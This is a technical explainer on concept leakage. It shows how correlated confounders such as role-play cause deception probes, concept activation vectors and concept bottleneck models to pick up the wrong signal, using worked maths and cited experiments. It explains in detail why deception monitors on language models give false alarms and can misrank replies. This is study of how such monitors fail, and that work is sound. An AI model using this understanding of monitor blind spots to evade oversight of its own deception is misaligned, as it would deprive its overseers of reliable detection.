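# Concept leakage: how correlated human concepts mislead probes, concept bottlenecks and deception monitors

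## Concepts, probes and bottlenecks: the background

A deception probe is a small classifier that scores how deceptive a language model's reply is, using numbers the model computes internally. Suppose an analyst trains one on deceptive replies, in which the model lies while playing a character such as a swindler or a spy, and honest replies, in which it answers as its ordinary assistant self. The probe separates the two sets perfectly, and the analyst labels its output "deceptive". Later a user asks the model to play a Victorian schoolmaster, who correctly explains that the Earth goes round the Sun, and the probe flags the reply. Every deceptive example in the training data was also role-play, so a detector of role-play would have done as well on that data as a detector of deception.

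The case is invented, but it resembles real ones. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues point out in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that several published lie-detection probes were trained on data in which the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) predicts the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) mentions a baseline deception probe that flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

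Concept leakage is information in a concept's score that the concept itself does not contain. When a concept is correlated with another property in a set of labelled examples, a score fitted to those examples can carry information about that property even though it is named after the concept.

"Concept" here means any property that humans name and label, such as "striped", "male" or "deceptive". A confounder is another property that a score can pick up in the concept's place, and it can be something as ordinary as which word is present. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that predicts from a language model's internals whether a word is a noun or a verb. Many words almost always occur in one grammatical category, so the classifier may be recognising particular words and inferring the category from them.

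### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. The speech model wav2vec2, which is small by current standards, has 12 main layers with 768 numbers each. A language model has a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so an analyst who wants "the activations for this reply" must first pick a layer and a position, or average over several.

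A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a concept label from those activations. The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. For a yes-or-no concept the recipe is short. The analyst collects inputs with and without the concept, runs each through the network, stores the activations h at the chosen layer, and attaches the label, 1 or 0. A fitting procedure, often logistic regression, then looks for a weight vector w, with one weight per activation, and a threshold t, such that w·h tends to lie above t for the examples labelled 1 and below it for the rest. (The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight.)

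For a toy layer with only two activations, the fit might return w = (1.5, −0.5) and t = 1. An input with activations (2, 1) then gets 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which is above the threshold, so the probe outputs yes. The logit is the margin over the threshold, here 1.5. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) turns it into a probability of about 0.82.

The weight vector is also a direction in activation space. Analysts often treat it as representing the concept, and it is then called a concept direction. A concept direction can also be computed more simply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose direction is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set.

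In both procedures, only the labels tie w to the concept, whether deception or stripes. Belinkov (2021) makes this dependence explicit in *Probing Classifiers* by writing a probe's performance as a function of the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the probe's own dataset. The probe's dataset is the audit set, the labelled examples an analyst brings to an already trained model, and the problem in the schoolmaster case began there. Belinkov noted that the effect of the audit set's size and composition was not well studied at the time.

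### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a concept direction that an analyst fits to test whether a network's output is sensitive to the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* for questions such as whether stripes matter when an image classifier classifies a photo as a zebra. The analyst gathers photos of striped things and a set of random photos, fits a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The analyst then checks whether moving a zebra photo's activations a tiny step along that vector raises or lowers the "zebra" logit. The directional derivative measures this effect and is the dot product of the CAV and the logit's gradient with respect to the activations. The TCAV score is the share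 of zebra photos for which this derivative is positive, so a score of 0.9 means that a small step along the "striped" vector raises the zebra logit for nine photos in ten. The method doesn't change the network, and the striped photos need not come from its training data.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the concepts built in from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to knee x-rays. The network first predicts ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the severity of the arthritis from those ten predictions alone. The first part of the model, g, maps the image x to the concepts, and the second part, f, maps the concepts to the answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls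 g the concept encoder and f the label predictor. Training requires images annotated with both the findings and the severity, but the trained model needs only the image.

Koh and colleagues distinguish three ways to train the two parts.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts, and the label predictor separately learns to predict the label from those annotations. The label predictor therefore doesn't receive the encoder's output, which contains mistakes, until the model is in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as a weakness of the method.

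Sequential training removes the mismatch. The encoder first learns the same way as before, and the label predictor then learns from its predictions.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum,

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the task loss measures errors in the final answer, the concept loss measures errors in the concepts, and λ is a positive number the developer picks. As λ grows, the result approaches sequential training. As λ shrinks towards zero, the concept labels stop mattering and what remains is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle. Only under joint training do errors in the final answer reach the encoder. With the other two methods the encoder has no incentive to learn anything about the answer ahead of the concept layer, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) observes.

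The encoder can also pass concept scores to the label predictor in several forms. A soft score is a probability between 0 and 1, or the logit behind it. A hard score is yes or no, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) obtains it by rounding the probability at 0.5. Suppose the encoder gives "bone spur" a probability of 0.82 for one x-ray and 0.97 for another. Both become 1 as hard scores, but soft scores keep the difference, and the label predictor can use it, whatever produced it. Usage of the terms varies slightly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" for a model with hard scores and independent training, and "soft CBM" for a jointly trained model with probabilities.

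The bottleneck makes concept interventions possible, in which a user replaces a predicted concept with its true value and the model recomputes the answer. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she sets that score to "absent" and checks whether the predicted severity drops. If the scores are probabilities, she enters 0 or 1. Logits have no natural value for "certainly absent" or "certainly present", so Koh and colleagues set them to the 5th or 95th percentile of the values that occurred in training. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that an intervention can also supply a hint, when the expert enters a finding before the model has processed the image.

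An intervention of this kind changes a number inside the model, so it does not show what would happen if the finding itself changed in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a model's swelling score can still improve its prediction.

### Mutual information and AUROC

Two quantities recur in the study of leakage. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a variable X is its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), which comes out in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and the mutual information between X and Y is

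I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains once Y is known.

Suppose 50 of 100 replies are deceptive and 50 are honest, so the label of a randomly chosen reply has 1 bit of entropy. If all the deceptive replies and none of the honest ones are role-play, whether a reply is role-play determines its label, and the mutual information between role-play and the label is 1 bit. If 25 replies in each half are role-play, knowing whether a reply is role-play doesn't help predict its label, and the mutual information is 0. If 40 of the deceptive replies and 10 of the honest ones are role-play, guessing the label from role-play is right 80 per cent of the time. The remaining entropy is about 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits.

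Belinkov describes fitting a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between activations and a property, and Parisini and colleagues build their leakage scores on the same quantity. But mutual information doesn't reflect how easy the information is to access. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold all the information in the picture, but nobody reading them could recognize the lion in time to escape. A linear probe's accuracy does depend on ease of access, because the probe can detect only what a weighted sum of the activations reveals.

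AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Medical testing uses the same measure, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it with a diseased and a healthy person in place of the two examples. Suppose a detector gives two deceptive replies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four deceptive–honest pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that the detector scores positives below negatives more often than above them.

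AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC even if its alarm level is badly placed. The choice of test examples matters more. A probe that responds only to role-play would score 1.0 on new replies from the analyst's two original sources. It would score 0 on a test set of truthful replies given in character and lies told out of character, because it would rank every truthful reply as more deceptive than every lie.

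### Decodable and used

A concept is decodable at a layer if a probe can predict it from the activations there, and it is used if changing it there changes the model's output. High probe accuracy shows only that something correlated with the label is decodable. Belinkov attributes the gap between decodability and use to the probing method, because the probe is trained after the network, on a different task, and its accuracy is calculated without reference to the network's predictions. Barez and colleagues note that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Shen and colleagues make a separate criticism, that accuracy doesn't measure how much of the representation the concept accounts for.

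To find out about use, somebody has to interfere with the network. Amnesic probing, one of the methods Barez and colleagues review, deletes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

In the toy layer from before, h = (2, 1) and w = (1.5, −0.5), so h·w and ‖w‖² both equal 2.5, and h′ = (0.5, 1.5). The product w·h′ is now zero, as it would be for any other input treated this way, so the probe can't use it to tell inputs apart. The analyst lets the network continue from h′ and compares its outputs with the originals. Activation patching instead copies the component along w from an input that has the concept into the processing of one that lacks it, and the analyst checks whether the output shifts accordingly.

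The results of both tests need careful interpretation. If deletion changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A large change may mean that deletion damaged other concepts that share the direction, which is plausible when a confounder is present.

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues accept using probes for early detection and triage, but reject using probing results to reach verdicts about a model's alignment or safety. That seems about right. A monitor can work on a signal the model never uses, as long as the signal correlates with deception wherever the monitor runs. A confounder makes that correlation unreliable. The probe that flagged the schoolmaster may even have found a direction the model uses heavily, since playing a role clearly affects what a model writes, but that direction would still be the wrong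 one for detecting deception.

### Leakage in the model and in the instrument

A concept bottleneck model can develop leakage during training. Parisini and colleagues give an example from cancer diagnosis. A tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under the microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread) are separate clinical concepts, but they correlate. If a grade score that also encodes stage improves the final prediction, joint training rewards the encoder for producing one. The label predictor then receives information about stage through the grade score, and the model's answer can depend on it.

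An analyst fits a probe or a CAV to a network that has already been trained. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take a reading without changing what they measure. A network might represent role-play and deception along separate directions, and the fitted w could still blend the two because fitting the audit set did not require separating them. The error is then in the probe, and a colleague with better examples could fit a different w to the same network and get a better detector. Fixing a leaky bottleneck requires retraining the model or changing what the encoder passes on, because the bottleneck's scores are part of the model's computation.

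The division is imperfect because a concept encoder also learns from labelled examples. Like a probe, it can pick up a confounder in the concept labels before the final task has any influence. The encoder's accuracy on held-out data may not reveal this. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the validation set has the same skew, a model that learned the wrong correlation can still show high concept accuracy.

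## How a linear probe absorbs a correlated concept

We can calculate by hand how large an error a skewed validation set can hide, using a model with only two concepts and two activations.

Let a be the concept the analyst wants to detect, such as deception, and b the confounder, such as role-play. Each is +1 when present and −1 when absent, and each is present in half the examples. Their correlation ρ is the average of the product ab, so they agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.8, they agree in 90 out of 100 replies: 45 are deceptive role-play and 45 are honest without role-play. Of the other 10, 5 are deceptive without role-play and 5 are honest role-play, such as a truthful reply in the voice of a Victorian schoolmaster.

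The layer has two activations,

h₁ = a + n₁ and h₂ = b + n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ². This imaginary network keeps the concepts neatly apart, one per activation. A probe with weights (1, 0) would respond to deception alone, and any weight on h₂ is leakage.

### The least-squares probe

A least-squares probe picks the weights that minimise the average squared gap between label and score, E[(a − w₁h₁ − w₂h₂)²]. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

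(1 + σ²)w₁ + ρw₂ = 1
ρw₁ + (1 + σ²)w₂ = ρ

The coefficients on the left are the variances and covariance of the activations. The right-hand sides are the average products of the label with h₁ and with h₂. The solution is

w₁ = (1 + σ² − ρ²)/D and w₂ = ρσ²/D, with D = (1 + σ²)² − ρ².

D only rescales the score and the threshold is 0 by symmetry, so only the relative sizes of the weights affect the classification. The weights are proportional to (1 + σ² − ρ², ρσ²). For ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, this gives (1.36, 0.8), so the "deception" probe gives role-play about 59 per cent as much weight as deception.

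The probe is working correctly. Because h₁ is a noisy reading of a, knowing b helps to predict a in this data. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) treats this as the easy case to explain, because the wanted feature is only partly informative and the unwanted one supplies missing information.

### The difference of means

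The simpler method uses only the two class averages. Among deceptive replies, h₁ averages 1 and h₂ averages ρ; among honest ones, the averages are −1 and −ρ. The difference is (2, 2ρ), so the direction is (1, ρ). At ρ = 0.8, role-play gets 80 per cent of the weight that deception gets, which is a worse result than with least squares.

The two answers differ by a variance correction. Within the deceptive replies, h₁ has variance σ², but h₂ has variance 1 − ρ² + σ² because only some of those replies are role-play. Dividing each entry of (1, ρ) by its variance gives (1/σ², ρ/(1 − ρ² + σ²)), which points the same way as the least-squares weights. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, prove that for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC than a probe along the covariance-corrected direction. The worked example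 fits that assumption only roughly, since b splits each class into two clusters. The best direction also depends on the data, and in data where the correlation holds, it includes the leak.

Both versions are in current use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) measures accuracy with the corrected direction but traces the model's circuits with the raw difference of means, because the raw direction is reportedly more causally involved in the model's output. If a confounder were present, the accuracy would be measured on a less leaky direction than the one used to trace the circuits. The paper also uses 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept. Balancing the classes doesn't affect ρ, which is nonzero in the worked example even though its classes are balanced.

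### What held-out accuracy rewards

With σ² = 1, the clean probe is right whenever the noise in h₁ does not flip the sign, which happens 84.1 per cent of the time. It flags 16 per cent of honest replies, whether or not they are role-play.

The least-squares score is 1.36h₁ + 0.8h₂, and its noise has standard deviation √(1.36² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.58. An honest plain reply scores −2.16 on average, 1.37 standard deviations below the threshold, so the probe flags about 9 per cent of such replies. An honest role-play reply scores −1.36 + 0.8 = −0.56 on average, only 0.35 standard deviations below the threshold, so the probe flags 36 per cent of them. Overall accuracy is still 88.7 per cent because honest role-play is rare in this data. The difference-of-means probe has an accuracy of 88.4 per cent and flags about 44 per cent of honest role-play replies.

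Both leaky probes therefore score more than four points higher than the clean one on held-out replies from the same source, so an analyst who compares probes on those replies will prefer either leaky probe. The next table repeats the least-squares calculation for other correlations. Its last column shows the same probe's score on a test set where role-play is equally common in both classes.

| ρ in the audit set | Weight on b relative to a | False positives, b absent | False positives, b present | Accuracy, same ρ | Accuracy, b balanced |
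|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 11% | 25% | 85.7% | 82.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 9% | 36% | 88.7% | 77.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 8% | 46% | 91.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 8% | 50% | 92.1% | 71.1% |

As the leak grows, the accuracy the analyst sees rises while accuracy on balanced data falls. Moving the threshold won't fix this, because the probe misranks replies. Given a deceptive plain reply and an honest role-play reply, the clean probe ranks the deceptive one higher 92 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the least-squares probe fitted at ρ = 0.8.

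The damage at ρ = 0.5 is modest. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found roughly the same in real language models. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and varied how often chosen pairs, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training data. Probes on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, matched the true labels about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it.

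In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested more directly whether held-out accuracy shows that a probe has learned an image concept. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected horseless images that the probe wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to tell those from other horseless images. Across 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74 per cent accuracy at detecting the concept despite having no examples of it in their training data, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

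However, the experiment doesn't establish that correlations are to blame, because a second probe trained on a perfectly clean probe's false positives would also detect deception. In the worked example, the clean probe's false positives are honest replies with unlucky noise in h₁. A difference-of-means probe that separates them from ordinary honest replies gets the direction (1, 0), which has no leak. With its threshold midway between the two averages, it detects deception with about 83 per cent accuracy.

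### No noise, and perfect correlation

When σ² = 0, h₁ equals a exactly, so b adds nothing and its least-squares weight is zero for any ρ below 1. The difference of means is still (1, ρ), because it doesn't depend on the noise. At ρ = 0.8 this direction classifies every reply correctly when there is no noise, but an honest role-play reply scores −0.2 where an honest plain one scores −1.8, so a small disturbance is enough to flip the role-play reply's classification. As the noise grows, the least-squares direction also approaches (1, ρ).

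At ρ = 1, as in the audit set behind the schoolmaster's false alarm, the least-squares weights are equal. The two concepts have identical labels, so no method that uses only these labels can tell them apart. The same problem affects truth probes when the labels for "true" match those for some other property. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about fully correlated concepts, and add that a couple of examples where the two labels differ are enough in principle.

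One way to use those few examples is to weight the four combinations of labels equally, which sets ρ to 0 and returns both formulas to (1, 0). *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) does this for two labels that tend to go together, whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. For a companion estimate, it also checks the rank of the design matrix to see whether the sampled combinations are varied enough to solve for separate directions. With the 100 replies above, equal weighting would give the 5 honest role-play replies as much total weight as the 45 honest plain ones, so any quirk those five share would carry over into the direction.

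### When the concept alone would be enough

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a max-margin probe can use other features even when the network represents deception clearly enough to separate the labels perfectly, contrary to what the noise-free case suggests.

A max-margin probe is the separating boundary whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, unregularised logistic regression trained by gradient descent converges very slowly to the max-margin direction. Perfect separation is common when activations outnumber examples. In the image experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, all 148 training sets were perfectly separable.

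Kumar and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 makes these assumptions, in the notation of the worked example:

1. The activations are frozen and disentangled. They split into z_a, the features that change when a changes, and z_b, the rest. Each can have many dimensions.
2. Some linear function of z_a alone gets every training label for a right.
3. Fit the best clean probe, the max-margin probe restricted to z_a, and call the examples nearest its boundary the margin points. On the margin points, some linear function of z_b also gets the labels for a right.
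4. The activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no threshold term.

The lemma's conclusion is that the max-margin probe on all the features puts non-zero weight on z_b.

The proof tilts the clean probe slightly and shows that its margin grows. Scale the clean probe w·z_a so that label times score is exactly 1 on the margin points, and therefore above 1 on every other example. Let ε be a unit vector for which ε·z_b has the right sign on every margin point, which the third assumption guarantees. For a small angle θ, define the tilted probe

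c_θ(z) = cos θ (w·z_a) + ‖w‖ sin θ (ε·z_b).

The tilted probe's weight vector has the same length as the clean probe's, ‖w‖, so its margin is larger if label times score now exceeds 1 for every example. On a margin point that product is cos θ + ‖w‖β sin θ, where β > 0 is the label times ε·z_b. (Kumar and colleagues write α for cos θ.) The tilt lowers the product by 1 − cos θ, about θ²/2, and raises it by about ‖w‖βθ. For a small enough angle the increase is larger, however weakly b's features favor the correct label. Examples off the margin started above 1, so a small tilt leaves them above 1 even where b's features favor the wrong label. The clean probe therefore can't be the max-margin one.

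In a plot with a's feature on the horizontal axis and b's on the vertical, two deceptive replies sit at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two honest ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The clean boundary is the vertical axis. It classifies all four correctly, and the nearest replies, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are at distance 1. Of these two, the deceptive reply is also higher in b, so tilting the boundary can move it away from both. The boundary farthest from its nearest replies is the diagonal from top left to bottom right. All four replies are then at distance 1.41, and the probe weights the two features equally. A new honest reply at (−1, 2), which looks mildly honest but is strongly in character, falls on the deceptive side, though the clean probe would have classified it as honest.

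The correlation between a and the sign of b across these four replies is zero. The lemma only requires b to track a among the hardest examples, and a table of label correlations for the whole audit set won't show whether it does. The difference of means, which leaked most in the noisy example, gives (1, 0) here and doesn't leak, so neither method is safe in general.

### How often the condition holds

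If z_a is a single number, Kumar and colleagues prove that the third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient. Adding one deceptive reply at (1, −1) to the picture makes the max-margin boundary vertical again. Nagarajan and colleagues had earlier studied this kind of case, with examples at all four corners of a rectangle. The max-margin probe there gives b no weight as long as each mismatched corner has at least one example, however rare such examples are. So a borderline honest role-play reply helps the analyst more than a great many obvious ones.

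But rare examples are unlikely to be the hardest. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights the more images it has to fit, presumably because a bigger sample contains harder cases. A small mismatched group therefore takes little weight to fit. The probe can use b for the large group, where a and b agree, and add a little weight on a's features to classify the exceptions correctly. Lemma 3.1 generalises their theorem by no longer requiring b's features to be two-valued, or to be independent of a's once the label is fixed.

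Even at the four corners, a probe trained by gradient descent can leak. The first step from zero weights follows the average of label times activations, which for balanced classes is the difference-of-means direction, (1, ρ). Later steps reduce b's share of the weight, but Nagarajan and colleagues show that this share shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. A probe trained for any realistic time therefore still puts some weight on b.

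A linear probe is more likely to rely on a correlated concept when the concept's feature has large values, because such a feature needs only a small weight and max-margin fitting favours small weights. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear classifier one feature equal to the label, a confounder ten times larger that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and 298 noise features. The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right, but scored below 40 per cent on test data where the confounder agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. It had used the confounder to classify most of the training examples and the noise features to memorise the exceptions, even though it had fewer weights than training examples.

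Puli and colleagues propose encouraging equal margins on all examples, and they prove that exactly equal margins eliminate the confounder in their set-up. The proof assumes that the wanted feature is exactly +1 or −1. In the four-reply picture, the leaky diagonal already gives every reply the same margin, so this remedy would change nothing.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, address scale by first whitening the activations, so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. On a standard benchmark of water and land birds, where the background correlates with the kind of bird, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. On a language benchmark where negation words correlate with contradiction, it made no significant difference.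 Their theory covers the two-concept model above with many extra noise activations. As the data grow, the whitened max-margin probe's weights on the two concepts approach (1 + σ² − ρ², ρσ²)/D, the least-squares weights derived earlier. So whitening removes the advantage of large features, but not the part of the leak that comes from noise in a's own reading.

### Which assumptions are idealised

Assuming a frozen representation does not restrict the analysis of a probe, because the underlying network is already trained. Kumar and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation because their paper also covers methods that retrain the representation to remove a concept.

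Assuming that z_a perfectly separates the labels is a strong assumption. High-dimensional activations often separate the labels, but this may require all the features, including noise, and a's features alone may not be enough. When they aren't, there is an additional reason for the probe to use the correlated concept, as in the noisy example, so relaxing the assumption hardly helps to produce a clean probe.

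Disentanglement is the least realistic of the assumptions. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that their analysis holds under any rotation of the features, so it requires perpendicular concept directions but not a separate neuron for each concept. Real concept directions can overlap. Suppose the activations are h = au + bv + noise, where a and b are the strengths of deception and role-play, and u and v are unit vectors that are not perpendicular. A probe along u then scores a + b(u·v) plus noise, so it responds to role-play even if the analyst knows u exactly. To be unaffected by b, a probe must be perpendicular to v, and the more nearly parallel u and v are, the less of a's signal it retains.

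The lemma also doesn't determine how large the leak is. The weight on b's features must be non-zero, but it could be negligible in a given probe or, as in the four-reply picture, as large as the weight on a.

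## How concept bottlenecks pass on more than their concepts

A leaky probe puts weight on a feature that belongs to another concept. The encoder of a concept bottleneck model can make the same mistake, but it can also leak when it uses only the right feature, because a graded soft score can carry more information than a yes-or-no concept.

### Extra information in soft scores

Suppose images differ only in a position x, spread evenly between −2 and 2, and an image counts as striped if x is above 0. A perfect encoder might output the probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is above 0.5 exactly when the image is striped. Anyone with that probability can calculate x. Now suppose the task is to pick out the images with x above 1. The true label "striped" allows 75 per cent accuracy, because half the striped images qualify and no others do. A label predictor that receives the soft score can be right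 every time by setting its threshold at 0.73 instead of 0.5. The label carries 0.31 bits about the answer and the soft score carries 0.81, even though the encoder makes no mistakes and was not trained to help with the task.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated concept leakage with handwritten digits. They removed all images of fours and fives, kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, and built a bottleneck with two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values can't help tell odd from even, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They finished training the encoder before introducing the odd-or-even task. The label predictor still reached 69 per cent accuracy on test images using only the encoder's probabilities for the two concepts.

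Their explanation is that a concept's probability depends on the input's distance from the decision boundary, so it also carries information about where the input lies. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images (the direction along which they vary most), and that component alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. The encoder was trained without any fours, so it had no real boundary to learn and its outputs were presumably all close to zero, yet the differences between these very small probabilities were apparently enough to carry the information.

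A second demonstration uses concepts that do occur in the data. Each example has two features and belongs to exactly one of three concepts. The true concept predicts the task label with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and the encoder identifies the concept 87 per cent of the time, so the two stages together should do worse than 74.5 per cent. They reach 95.9 per cent, against 99.3 per cent for a network that works from the raw features. Plots of the scores show that the encoder bends the original feature plane only slightly, which preserves the boundary between the task labels. When Mahinpei and colleagues squashed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5 per cent, so how useful the concepts appeared depended partly on the output function. They warn that a highly predictive "increased tremor" score doesn't establish that tremor and Parkinson's disease are associated in the data.

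Joint training also rewards a bottleneck for passing on information beyond its concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested this on the knee x-rays by building bottlenecks with only one of the ten clinical findings and comparing each with an "oracle" that receives the finding's true value. The oracle's error in predicting severity ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. The joint model's error stayed between 0.44 and 0.50 whichever finding it had, hardly worse than its 0.42 with all ten, because the score named after that one finding was working as an estimate of severity.

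The sequential models did much worse, with errors from 0.56 to 0.76, and the paper treats them as roughly equal to the oracle. But their error was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten findings and equal for the other. A model that estimates a finding from the x-ray shouldn't beat one that is given the true finding, unless the estimate contains extra information. This looks like a milder case of what happened with the digits.

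### When a concept is missing

The incentive is strongest when the annotated concepts don't determine the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, x, y and z. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was yes if at least two were. They annotated only the concepts for x and y.

A model given the true values of those two concepts could reach an AUROC of at most 0.875. Half of the yes examples have both concepts present and rank above every no example. The other half have one present, so they rank above the half of the no examples that have neither and tie with the rest. This gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, which a network trained on the true values also achieved. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Its final prediction used only two scores, so information about z must have come through them, and each score predicted the sign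 of z with an AUROC of about 0.75.

To keep other information out of the named scores, Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model an extra, unlabelled score for whatever the annotations leave out. The named scores still predicted the sign of z, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69. They also report that the extra score failed to converge on the missing concept, because its AUROC for z averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. That average is hard to interpret, because training doesn't fix the direction of an unlabelled score, and an AUROC near 0 reveals the sign of z as fully as one near 1. The wide spread suggests that the extra score did capture z in some runs, though not reliably.

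Annotating all three concepts reduced the leakage but didn't eliminate it. Each concept's score then predicted the other two concepts with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.67. Because the concepts are independent, a score with no leakage would have an AUROC of 0.5.

### Decorrelated scores

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, is meant to prevent mixing by changing a layer inside the network. It makes the layer's dimensions uncorrelated, then rotates them so that examples of each named concept score highest along that concept's axis. Any remaining dimensions stay unnamed.

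Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and v = u², their correlation is zero, but u determines v. Whitening removes only linear dependence.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested a whitened network on digits from 1 to 6, with the task of recognising those below 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left "is 3" out. The network passed all three of the method's purity checks. They then trained a small separate network to predict a concept from one dimension at a time, and it predicted any of the three concepts from any dimension with over 95 per cent accuracy.

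Much of that success has a simpler cause than nonlinear dependence. In an image network, each "dimension" is a whole map of activations, in effect a small filtered picture in which the digit is still easy to recognise, but the purity checks reduce each map to one number before testing it. The result shows that the other concepts can be decoded from each map. It doesn't prove that the classifier used them, because only pooling, averaging and a single linear layer follow the whitened maps in this network. The weights of that linear layer are more worrying, because reading them as measures of importance would lead to the wrong conclusion. The dimension for "is 1" got a weight of 0.874 and the one for "is 2" got 0.056, though the two concepts matter equally for the task. This was also a favourable run, since in most attempts only one of the two dimensions aligned well with its concept.

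### What rounding removes

The leakage in all these cases depends on graded scores, so rounding them to "yes" or "no" reduces it. A rounded score holds at most 1 bit. In the example with the position x, rounding cuts the information about the answer from 0.81 bits to 0.31, exactly what the concept contains. In the digit data without fours and fives, rounding would most likely turn every score into "no" and leave the label predictor no better than chance.

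However, several hard scores together can hold several bits. Mahinpei and colleagues used a bottleneck with meaningless concepts to classify images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 as even or odd. A random flat boundary through the space of pixel values defined each concept.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard scores | Accuracy, soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
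| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft scores approach the 99 per cent that a network gets from the pixels, while the hard ones level off. Even the hard scores are better than one might expect from random concepts, probably partly because the experiment drew its boundaries by giving every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. With no negative weights, each "random" concept roughly measures how much ink is on the page, which helps tell digits apart because zeros and sixes generally take more ink than ones and sevens.

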